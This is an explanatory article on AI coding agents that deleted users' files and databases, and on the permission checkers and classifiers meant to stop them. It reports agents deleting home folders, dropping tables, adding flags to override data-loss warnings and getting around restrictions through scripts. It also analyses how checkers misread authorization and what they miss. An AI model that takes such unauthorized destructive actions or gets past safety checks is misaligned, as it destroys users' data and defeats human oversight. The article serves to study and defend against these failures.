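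Running `terraform state list` at this point would have shown everything in the state file, including the course database, which was not on the list of duplicates. Terraform also normally lists everything it is about to delete and waits for approval before destroying anything. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command that deleted the database ran with automatic approval, which skips that pause. The user grizmaldi, commenting on the earlier `apply` step in the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), wrote that confirming the plan is the whole point of having two steps.

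Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so he can't lose it by changing laptops, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. Shared storage addresses the mistake about what exists. Reviewing the plans can also catch a mistake about which resources a command targets, but only if he reads the list of targets. On the night of the deletion, he saw `terraform destroy` and approved it because he shared the agent's false belief.

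### Whether a better label would have saved the files

Misclassification does not explain Gupta's case well. Moving files is an ordinary operation, the user had asked for it, and it would have destroyed nothing if the folder had existed. A checker could have labeled the command destructive only if it had detected that the folder was missing, and then it could simply have reported that to the agent.

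The checker doesn't need information about the folder, because it can treat every move that is capable of overwriting something as destructive, whatever is on the disk. On Linux, the wording of the command largely shows whether a move can overwrite files. The GNU manual describes options for `mv` that ask before overwriting, refuse to overwrite, or overwrite without asking, and says that when a command contains more than one of them, only the last takes effect. A checker would have to respect that order, but it could do so without looking at any files. If Gupta's files did overwrite one another, this rule would have flagged the command in time.

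The rule has a high false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless actions that a check blocks. Suppose an agent makes 500 ordinary moves in a month and two of them would replace a file that somebody wants. The rule catches both but also interrupts the user for the 498 harmless moves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a user complaint that Gemini CLI set off too many permission prompts because it tended to write files through shell commands. After enough false alarms, a user in Gupta's position would probably have approved the harmful move too.

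A harness can avoid most of the false alarms by asking for confirmation only when something already has the destination's name. Windows does this when somebody types a `move` command by hand. But such a check reads the disk, so it is a way of correcting the agent's belief, and with several files it has to run again before each move. In the three-file example, moving `a.txt` overwrites nothing, and the danger appears only once `a.txt` has become `project`. Alternatively, the harness could forbid overwriting in every move. That would stop the second file in the example and raise no alarm over moves that overwrite nothing, though a few legitimate replacements would fail and the agent would have to ask for them.

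The command at DataTalks.Club was clearly destructive. It has "destroy" in its name, and Grigorev knew what it did because he teaches Terraform. He had authorized destroying one set of servers and forbidden destroying another, but nobody could tell from the command which set it would destroy.

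## Working out what a command will destroy

To classify an action, a checker has to predict its effect and then decide whether the user authorized that effect. The name `terraform destroy` makes clear that the command destroys something, but not what. A deletion that looks routine can reach far outside the project, and some commands that wipe data don't contain a word like "delete". When a command would delete a home folder, predicting that is harder than deciding whether the user authorized it, because hardly anybody wants their home folder deleted.

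### One argument too many

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository, the folder that holds a project's code. *The blast radius principle* (2026) prints three commands from the session. The first two delete a folder called `packages/` and two settings files, all inside the project. The third went further:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

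It has these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `rm` | Delete |
| `-r` | Include folders and everything in them |
| `-f` | Don't ask for confirmation |
| `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` | Three folders inside the current one |
| `~/` | The user's home folder |

A tilde at the start of an argument is shorthand for the home folder. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces it with the full path before starting `rm`. For a Mac user named Ana, `~/` becomes `/Users/ana/`. So `rm` receives the paths of four folders and deletes the folders one after another.

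A Mac's home folder holds the desktop, the documents and the keychain, where the system stores passwords. The folder also held Claude Code's login details, according to a copy of the post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*.

Nobody knows why the agent added `~/`. Docker offers three guesses: the agent thought the cleanup included the home folder, it took `~/` for harmless filler, or it reproduced a pattern from its training data. Another possible explanation comes from a bug report of 28 November 2025, which Docker also describes. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, which the shell expanded to the real home folder. The safe command would have been `rm -rf ./~`, because the shell only expands a tilde at the start of an argument. If the old repository contained a folder named `~`, a listing could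 have shown it as `~/` next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`, and the agent could have copied all four names. No published evidence shows that the repository had such a folder.

The agent could probably have recognised that `~/` means the home folder. The Reddit post includes an explanation by Claude that immediately identifies the argument. The explanation refers to "your log" and "the Claude Code instance", so the user seems to have pasted the log into a separate session. Claude had the benefit of hindsight, since the user already knew that the files were gone, but the explanation shows that a model could work out the command's effect from its text.

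Some commenters in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage doubted that the deletion had happened. Another, maxbond, was unsure whether the story was real, but quoted the user as saying this was their first problem with "yolo mode", an informal name for running an agent without permission prompts. If the user meant bypassPermissions, the default setting would have shown them the command before it ran.

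Mike Wolak's case, from two months earlier, differs in this respect. Wolak, a developer, filed a bug report on 21 October 2025 about a deletion on Ubuntu, which he was running inside Windows. According to Docker, Claude Code had run `rm -rf` starting from the root, the folder that contains everything else. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, which Wolak's account didn't own. Every file the account did own was gone. Anthropic tagged the report as a bug and a security matter.

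Wolak had left the prompts on. Docker says the permission system failed to detect how the command would expand "before the user approved it", which leaves the sequence unclear. Wolak may have approved a prompt that didn't show the target, a saved approval from an earlier session may have covered the command, or the check may have failed.

Docker's account doesn't include the command. An empty variable would explain the error messages about `/bin` and `/etc`, whereas a tilde that expanded to Wolak's home folder would not, because those folders lie outside it. Suppose a cleanup script contains `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*`, where `$BUILD` should hold a build folder's path. If the variable is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing and the argument becomes `/*`, meaning every folder at the top of the system. A prompt showing the original text would look like a request to empty a build folder. This is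 only a guess about Wolak's case, but programmers have made the mistake for decades.

### The same mistake in newer models

Better models still make these errors. On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released the day before, had deleted most of the files on his Mac. He was using OpenAI's Codex in a high-autonomy mode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent meant to review work expanded `$HOME` wrongly during a cleanup and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`.

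`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the path of the home folder, where many programs keep their settings. Developers sometimes point it at an empty temporary folder to test a program without touching the real settings. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated a handful of deletions and found that most began with the model attempting this. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he says the model tries to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory and "mistakenly deletes $HOME instead".

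The post doesn't give the commands, but it is easy to construct a pair that would do this:

```
HOME=/tmp/trial npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `$HOME` for that one command only. On the second line, `$HOME` has its usual value again, so the shell passes the real home folder to `rm`. An agent that thinks the change is still in effect has a false belief about the target, so it would wrongly predict that the command will delete `/tmp/trial`.

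In Shumer's case, the reported command contains the full path. If the sub-agent wrote it that way, the model had already made the substitution, and the target was visible in the command. A check that compared the target with the home folder's location would have caught the command.

In a loss in August 2026, the danger was harder to see in the command's text. A developer named Guillemot wanted a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete the folder afterwards. According to 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese press report, Claude Fable 5 wrote the script and then started a second model instance to check it for dangers. Claude Code's safeguards switched that review to an older model, Opus 4.8. The reviewer tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home folder, and the test passed. It then cleaned up by deleting the folder whose path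 was stored in a variable, but that variable still held the home folder's path from the test. Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes before he could stop it.

A checker would have had to trace the variable back to the test to predict what that cleanup step would do. The step was correct for a variable holding a temporary path, and only the variable's value was unusual.

### Commands that don't mention deletion

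A checker can at least recognize `rm` as a deletion command, but the text of some database commands doesn't show that they might delete data. Prisma and Drizzle let programmers describe a database's tables in a schema file and then update the database to match. The main command for this is `prisma db push` in Prisma and `drizzle-kit push` in Drizzle. Replit's agent ran a script with a similar name.

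Suppose the web shop's live database has three tables: `customers`, `orders` and `gift_cards`. A colleague added `gift_cards` directly to the database last month and never put it in the schema file. The owner now asks the agent to store customers' phone numbers. The agent adds a `phone` field to the schema file and runs a push. The tool compares the two:

| Table | Schema file | Live database | Change needed to match the file |
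|---|---|---|---|
| `customers` | Has `phone` | Lacks `phone` | Add the column |
| `orders` | Present | Present | None |
| `gift_cards` | Absent | 1,200 rows | Drop the table |

The push treats the schema file as a complete description of the database, so it deletes any table missing from the file. The owner asked only for a new column, but the push also deletes the table that holds the record of every gift card. On a development copy that never had that table, the same command only adds the column. Gift cards appear in neither the command nor the agent's edit to the schema file, so a checker has to know what is in the live database to predict the loss.

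These tools warn about lost data, but their warnings can lead an agent to the wrong command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, quotes the hint that appears when a warning stops an unattended run: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to get the command to finish will often add the flag. The equivalent flag for `drizzle-kit push` is `--force`. Madden says an agent asked for a single schema field dropped 87 tables this way, in a project whose settings file pointed to production.

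`prisma migrate reset` is more drastic because it wipes the database. Someone who didn't know the tool might think it only resets the list of migrations, which are files of commands that change a database's structure. Older versions of Prisma suggested the command whenever the database was in a state they couldn't handle, so an agent could run it just by following the tool's advice.

Even planning a change could delete data. Older versions of Prisma worked out a migration by replaying the project's past migrations in a second, disposable database, which they emptied at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Prisma usually created this database itself, but with some hosting companies the developer had to supply its address. Anyone who entered the production database's address there would lose the live data by running a planning command.

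### Three ways to predict the effect

The simplest method is to compare the command with a list of dangerous text. Yurukusa, in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, published a short script that makes Claude Code refuse any command containing certain strings, including `rm -rf ~` and `rm -rf /`. It does badly on small variations:

| Command | Contains a listed string? | What it deletes |
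|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~/` | Yes | The home folder |
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | No | The home folder and three others |
| `rm -r -f ~` | No | The home folder |
| `rm -rf /tmp/build` | Yes | A temporary folder |

The second row is the December command. The script would have let it through because three harmless folders separate `rm -rf` from the tilde.

Developers can add more patterns, but a longer list still covers only the ways of writing a command that somebody has thought of. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex's list grew to cover `rm -f -r`, `rm --recursive --force` and deletions built with pipes, which pass one command's output to another.

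Expanding the arguments as the shell would, then comparing the resulting folders with the ones that need protection, works better. Claude Code now asks for confirmation before running `rm` on critical paths such as `~`, even in the mode that skips other prompts, according to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026). OpenAI made a similar change after the July deletions. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it. A reliable check of this kind would have stopped the December command.

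A check of what a command will delete must handle paths exactly as the system does. Yurukusa lists a case in which a folder inside a project was really a link to the user's home folder, and Claude Code followed it and deleted everything there. In a report on Cursor's forum, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user says that because of broken quotation marks, a command meant to delete one folder started deleting from the top of drive D: instead. A feature request for Google's Antigravity, *Feature Request(antigravity-cli & antigravity 2)*, warns that a permission rule containing `~` never matches anything if the program stores the tilde without expanding it.

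Scripts are a bigger problem. On frontpage, the commenter chr15m points out that an agent can write a deletion into a file and then run the file, so that the second command contains only the file's name. Another commenter had seen Claude Code get around a restriction by running a Python script. A checker could read the script, but computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever delete a given file. To catch every deletion, a checker therefore has to block everything it can't analyze, which in practice would include many ordinary project scripts.

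Another method is to have a second model predict what the command will do. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode. Codex has Guardian, a sub-agent that, according to Vaughan, reviews requests to cross the boundaries set for the main agent. A model can spot `~/` anywhere in a command, and can probably recognize that a push can drop tables, even if nobody has listed the exact spelling.

The reviewer can't work from facts it hasn't been given. If it is shown only `prisma db push`, it can flag that the command might drop a table but not that it will drop `gift_cards`. The same problem arises when a command uses a variable whose value was set twenty steps earlier. Developers can let the reviewer run commands to find out, but then it becomes another agent that can delete things. Reviewing agents reportedly carried out both Shumer's deletion and Guillemot's. A reviewer that can only answer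 "allow" or "block" avoids this danger, though it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

There is weak evidence that review helps. Sottiaux says the Codex deletions most commonly happened with automatic review turned off. But those users were also running Codex without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach, so either safeguard might have prevented the deletions.

The remaining method is to have the tool declare what it is about to do. A database tool has to compute its changes before making them, so it can report the effect without anyone guessing from the command's name. Terraform's plan already works this way. Prisma 8, which Madden presents as the solution to agents' deletions, attaches one of four classes to every operation:

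- "Additive" operations add something, such as the `phone` column.
- "Widening" operations presumably loosen an existing rule, for example by letting a column be empty.
- "Data" operations presumably change the contents of rows.
- "Destructive" operations remove something, such as the `gift_cards` table.

Other software can read the class as a field, so a harness could let additive changes run and hold destructive ones for approval without interpreting any database commands. In an unattended run, Prisma 8's `db update`, the successor to `db push`, refuses destructive changes and returns a list of them. For the web shop, that list should include the `gift_cards` table.

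The agent can still add `-y` to accept the changes. This is safer than the old `--accept-data-loss` flag because it accepts only the operations in the current plan, rather than whatever the command turns out to destroy. But an agent that used to add the old flag to get past an error may well add `-y` for the same reason.

A declaration is also limited by the tool's categories. Overwriting every customer's address destroys information without removing a table, and whether a harness stops it depends on which class Prisma assigns and how the harness handles that class. The class doesn't reflect the data's value, so dropping an abandoned test table counts as destructive, just as dropping the orders table does. Most programs that agents run, including `rm`, make no such declaration.

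The experiment by Hua and colleagues indirectly supports the general idea. Their system detected more rule violations once agents recorded authorizations and important actions as structured data, while the false-positive rate rose only from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. However, the system judged actions after they were taken, and predicting an action's effect beforehand is harder.

Prisma already had a cruder safeguard before version 8, one that didn't require predicting a command's effects. Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects that an agent is running one of its most destructive commands, it refuses to proceed until a human explicitly consents. This works well for `migrate reset`, which always wipes the database. But it depends on Prisma detecting the agent, and a list of forbidden commands is poorly suited to commands that are only sometimes destructive.

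### Whether to blame the tool

Madden argues that the deletions are "tool failures" and "aren't really agent failures". For decades, the makers of database tools have expected users to know what they are doing and have blamed them for any loss. Agents fall into the same traps as new users, only faster. If a tool has a command that wipes everything, recommends it when something goes wrong and prints the flag that overrides the warning, an agent will eventually use it. Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command. It also records in each database which schema version that database satisfies, and it won't run a migration planned for a different version.

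Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument, since the post promotes its new version and a forthcoming service for its own hosted databases. The argument is still strong for `migrate reset`, because an agent can't run a command that has been removed, whatever it believes or intends. It is weaker for the push that dropped 87 tables. If the agent saw a warning about data loss and added a flag to ignore it, it had enough information to classify the action correctly. Madden's own remark that agents often don't respect warnings describes a fault in the agents, even if better tools can make that fault less harmful. The argument also doesn't extend easily to `rm`, because people need it to delete folders and it has no information about which ones they want to keep.

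An agent can also bypass the tool. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting to it directly. In the web shop, an agent with the address and password could send `DROP TABLE gift_cards` straight to the database, and Prisma would have no chance to classify or refuse the operation. Prisma 8 would report that the database no longer matched its record only at its next check, after the table was gone. Madden's "real fix" is to keep those credentials away from the agent. The planned service would back up the database and then run migrations remotely, and the agent would hold only a token for requesting migrations.

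## Deciding whether a destructive action was authorized

*The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a field report by Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), describes two coding agents that deleted tables from production systems, and a review found that they had done what their developers wanted. Three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed their work, and their development environments held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of their agents issued the `DROP TABLE` commands during ordinary debugging. Each table was scratch space that the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild, and the team lost no production data.

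The review drew on agent settings, session records and database logs. These sources are confidential, so outsiders can't check the account, and all three writers work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. But the account is plausible, because developers routinely delete scratch tables.

A checker that only predicted effects would have correctly labeled both commands as destructive and stopped them unnecessarily. The same command run on a table of customers' orders would have been a disaster. To tell these cases apart, a checker has to establish what the developer wanted deleted.

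### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, distinguishes two ways an agent can do damage without an attacker and without pursuing a goal of its own. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, such as by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. An agent that makes an honest mistake is wrong about the blast radius, meaning everything the action can damage. It may take a shared resource for a test one, or somebody else's branch for its own.

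An overeager action is a misclassification because the agent is wrong about what the user authorized, whereas in an honest mistake the agent has a false belief about the target of its action.

In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history, and developers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent probably knew these branches were on the server, since it had just listed them there, so its action looks overeager.

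In another example, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a cluster of shared computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. If it did, the agent was mistaken about the owner, but it was also overeager because it guessed when it could have asked.

Guesses of this kind are common in experiments. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, each worded 32 ways, and let them act without confirmation. When the request named a unique target, the agents acted on a wrong one in 9.6 percent of the runs in which they acted. This rose to 75.1 percent when the request said something like "the old one" and several candidates fitted. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm. Moving the task from a contained setting to a shared or production one, where a mistake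 would do more damage, hardly changed how often the agents acted (65.5 percent against 64.0).

Stating the limits of a task also changes what agents do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorized. The agent took overeager actions in 17.1 percent of the scenarios without that statement and in none with it.

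Anthropic's defense against both overeager actions and honest mistakes is to block the action. A checker can catch an overeager action by comparing the command with what the user said. To catch an honest mistake, it also needs correct information about whatever the agent got wrong.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the second model in Claude Code's auto mode the classifier. Most actions never reach it. As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, an action passes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

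1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also applies the user's saved rules, except for broad ones that would allow almost any code to run.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control, the system that records a project's past states.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier's fast first stage, which answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
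4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

The web shop's rule treated every npm script as routine. Auto mode suspends rules like that, so the classifier would have evaluated the database reset.

The two stages save time and money because most commands clear the first stage, and only the rest need slower, more expensive reasoning.

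The classifier follows rules written in plain English. It first checks whether a rule blocks the action, then whether an exception applies, and then whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, and a few rules, such as the one against sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says.

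Several of the default rules depend on who created the item being deleted. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the classifier lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. It blocks Claude from deleting a stored resource that Claude didn't create, unless the user named that resource. Who created an item is a sensible but imperfect guide to what the user wants. The developers in the field report had made the scratch tables themselves, so auto mode would probably have blocked both deletions unless they had named the tables.

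Wrongly blocking an action does little harm. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around it. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, the file in which a project keeps its standing instructions. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote, along with the results of its tool calls, from the classifier's input.

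It removes the agent's own text because a model can produce a convincing excuse for a bad action, such as "this target is definitely agent-owned", and another model might accept it. It removes the results because an attacker's text can enter through them. If a web page contains instructions to delete a folder, the agent may follow them, but the classifier never receives the page.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

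The design has a drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent runs a command to cancel job abc123, an ID the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the ID by listing the user's jobs, or it may have made it up. The classifier can't determine which, or whose job it is, because it doesn't see tool results, where any such list would appear.

### What the error rates mean

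Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose a long session contains 1,000 harmless calls and three dangerous ones. On average, the two stages together block four of the harmless calls and two or three of the dangerous ones. More than half of the blocks are therefore false alarms, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.4%, because harmless calls are so much more common.

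If the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the three dangerous calls gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 percent. Using only the first stage would lower that chance to about 19 percent, but the classifier would also block 85 harmless calls. The misses may not be independent, because if the classifier mistakes one remark by the user for permission for all three calls, all three may get through.

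The 17 percent is uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent, so the chance of a miss in the example session could be from about 25 to 65 percent. The false-positive rate is much more certain, between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, because it is based on 10,000 calls.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. The 52 actions are also ones that somebody noticed, and those that escape people's notice may be harder for a classifier as well. Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number" and says auto mode is a clear improvement on running without checks but arguably a step back from careful manual approval. (Most manual approval isn't careful, and auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in a later Anthropic study.)

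Auto mode did much worse on a harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code was given 128 maintenance tasks in which the goal was clear but the target, the risk or the extent of the damage was deliberately vague. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond the scope set by the reference answers. This was partly because 36.8 percent of all the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier did not review. When the expected command-line tool was missing, for example, agents cleaned up artifacts by editing the file that listed them. But the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the out-of-scope actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones.

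Ji and colleagues point out that these figures are consistent with Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains few requests this ambiguous. The figures also show that a single miss rate is little help in predicting how the classifier will handle a vague request.

### Danger recognized, permission misread

Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that in most of them it had correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had wrongly treated something the user had said as authorization for it.

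In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes for a project). The agent force-pushed, and the classifier treated the remark as permission, although cleaning up a pull request doesn't have to involve overwriting its history. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's earlier approval of one similar action as general permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

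The test results suggest that this often goes wrong in the second stage. The first stage missed 6.6 percent of the 52 actions, or three or four. Both stages together missed about nine, so the second stage released about five actions that the first had flagged. Reasoning removed most of the false alarms, but it also gave the model more opportunity to find permission in the user's words.

An incidental result in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weight auto mode gives to the user's words. To test whether auto mode would allow calls that a task didn't need, the researchers instructed the agent to propose such calls. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. When they moved it to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, auto mode refused some. Even then, it allowed about 30 percent of the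 unneeded calls, weighted by potential harm, while four research systems in their standard configurations allowed 8 to 13 percent. But auto mode refused almost nothing that the tasks authorized.

Models can judge permission well when the evidence is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the authorization changes. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's authority to issue refunds is active, and forbidden after somebody revokes it. Two of eight reviewing systems judged all 160 test cases correctly. Three others both allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones.

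Those scenarios come with a written policy and a record of who granted which permissions. A coding session usually has only remarks like "clean up the PR", and the user may not have decided whether that includes a force-push.

### Why auto mode now checks the repository

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the classifier lacked context about the environment. Users can help with the first problem by wording their requests more clearly. The second requires giving the classifier facts about the environment, one of which Claude Code now supplies itself.

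The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last recorded state, destroying any edits the developer has made since then. A classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands cannot distinguish a harmless reset from one that destroys a day's work. The agent may have just run `git status`, which lists unrecorded changes, but Claude Code removes the output from the classifier's input.

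Later versions of Claude Code run `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, including `rm -rf`, and tell the classifier whether there is any. This keeps most of the protection against planted instructions, because the information comes from a fixed command that Claude Code itself runs.

Anthropic added this context while strengthening auto mode against attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic also added whether a repository was public to the classifier's input, and wrote new rules about sharing data. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from `git status`. The attacks were also more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so the figures don't show how often the classifier now misses overeager actions.

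`git status` also normally leaves out files that git is configured to ignore, which often include local databases and files containing passwords. It doesn't cover production databases or folders outside the repository.

### Two cases from 2025 under these rules

Auto mode didn't exist in 2025, and neither Replit's agent nor Gemini CLI would have used it. The reasoning below is based on auto mode's documented design and has not been tested.

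Replit's agent ran `npm run db:push` during a code freeze. If Lemkin stated the freeze in his messages, the classifier would have received it together with the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a boundary such as "don't push" as grounds for blocking until the user lifts it, even where the default rules would allow the action. The classifier would also have received the rule in replit.md if that rule had been in CLAUDE.md. To apply the freeze, the classifier, like the agent, would have needed only to identify the command as a change.

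The classifier might still have let the command through. Compaction could have hidden the freeze from the classifier as well as from the agent. The classifier could also have misread a request from Lemkin to fix the app as permission, which is its most common kind of mistake. Nobody can check this without his prompts. Auto mode would have done little to enforce the freeze on code changes, because the app's code is inside the project folder, where edits skip the classifier.

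The classifier would probably have allowed Gemini CLI's move commands. Gupta had asked the agent to put his files in a new folder that he named. The classifier would have received that request, a command to create the folder and a command to move the files there, none of which suggests that files would disappear. Any sign that `mkdir` had failed would have been in the command's output, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input. If `mkdir` failed silently, as Gemini guessed, somebody would have had to check the disk to find out.

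### How much a checker must know about the target

The Replit and Gemini CLI cases lead to different conclusions because a total ban makes most facts about the target irrelevant. The narrower the user's instruction, the more a checker has to know to apply it.

| Instruction | What the checker must know |
|---|---|
| Change nothing (Replit) | That the command changes something |
| Cancel my job | Who owns the job with that number |
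| Delete only the duplicates (DataTalks.Club) | Which resources the state file lists |
| Move my files to the new folder (Gemini CLI) | Whether the folder exists |

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the instruction and the facts each contribute. They recorded what three coding agents did on Ji and Li's deliberately vague tasks, then resubmitted the same actions to the agents' checkers without carrying them out, changing one condition at a time.

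Most of the errors came from incomplete instructions. Of 143 actions that went beyond the reference answers, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For instance, one request asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, and the checker approved deleting someone else's. The checkers missed far fewer unauthorized actions when Yang and colleagues added a sentence specifying whose files were meant, in which environment and for which component.

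| Checker | Out-of-scope actions | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

False alarms also fell, from 42 to 2 percent for Claude Code. The exact figures are uncertain, since the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 10, 13 and 16 misses on different occasions, but the drop is much larger than this variation. Changing to a stronger model didn't help Codex, whose checker missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with the stronger one.

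Facts about the target made no overall difference when the limits of the user's permission were unstated. Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure with nine models, and the checkers missed 58 percent of the out-of-scope actions without tool outputs and 62 percent with them. This makes sense because a checker that knows a file belongs to a colleague has no reason to protect it unless the user's permission was limited to their own files.

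Once the request stated the limits, giving the checkers more facts helped. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and even with explicit rules the checkers missed 60 percent of the wrongful cancellations. They missed 4 percent when they also received the earlier outputs, which showed who owned each job. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive those outputs. This protects it against planted instructions, but makes it more likely to miss a wrongful cancellation when a user asks the agent to "cancel my job".

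Even a checker with both kinds of information can decide badly. Codex separately rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run where the limits were stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually noting that the damage would be small or reversible.

The limits in this experiment came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some of them. A user asking for a routine cleanup is also unlikely to write out the owner, environment and component each time, though a standing file of rules could cover part of this.

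Users can also authorize a specific command without wanting everything it does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a request to run a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the agent to run that command, but the script also dropped three tables that the user had not asked to delete.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model what changed. In one case, a script shrank a database from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command and Caper restored the copy. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the script that did the migration.

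Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with such hidden damage, each paired with a harmless task in which the request and the command were the same. Damage occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks under auto mode's design and in 6.9 percent under Caper. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier in both, so the first figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Caper's reviewer blocked something in 1.0 percent of the harmless tasks when it received the observed effects. When it received a model's prediction of the effects instead, it prevented about as much damage but blocked something in 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks.

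A checker can test a command by running it only where the system can undo the effects. Caper cuts off the network and restores local files, so it couldn't have tried `terraform destroy` on Grigorev's Amazon servers and then undone it. For a remote target, the checker has to gather facts without changing anything, such as by running a read-only query or reading Terraform's list of what it is about to delete.

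## Permission settings and approval prompts: the Antigravity and Kiro cases

Checking a command against the facts only helps if the software pauses before running it, which depends largely on the user's settings. On 27 November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's D: drive while he had it set to run commands without asking. Amazon blamed a different kind of permission, the access an engineer's account had, for a disruption the following month at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing division.

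### Clearing a cache

The user, whom the press calls Tassos M, is a photographer and graphic designer from Greece. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he isn't a developer and knows only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He was using Antigravity, which Google had launched nine days earlier, to build a program for rating photos and sorting them into folders. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* adds that the app's server needed a restart and that he asked the agent to delete its cache, temporary files that the app can rebuild.

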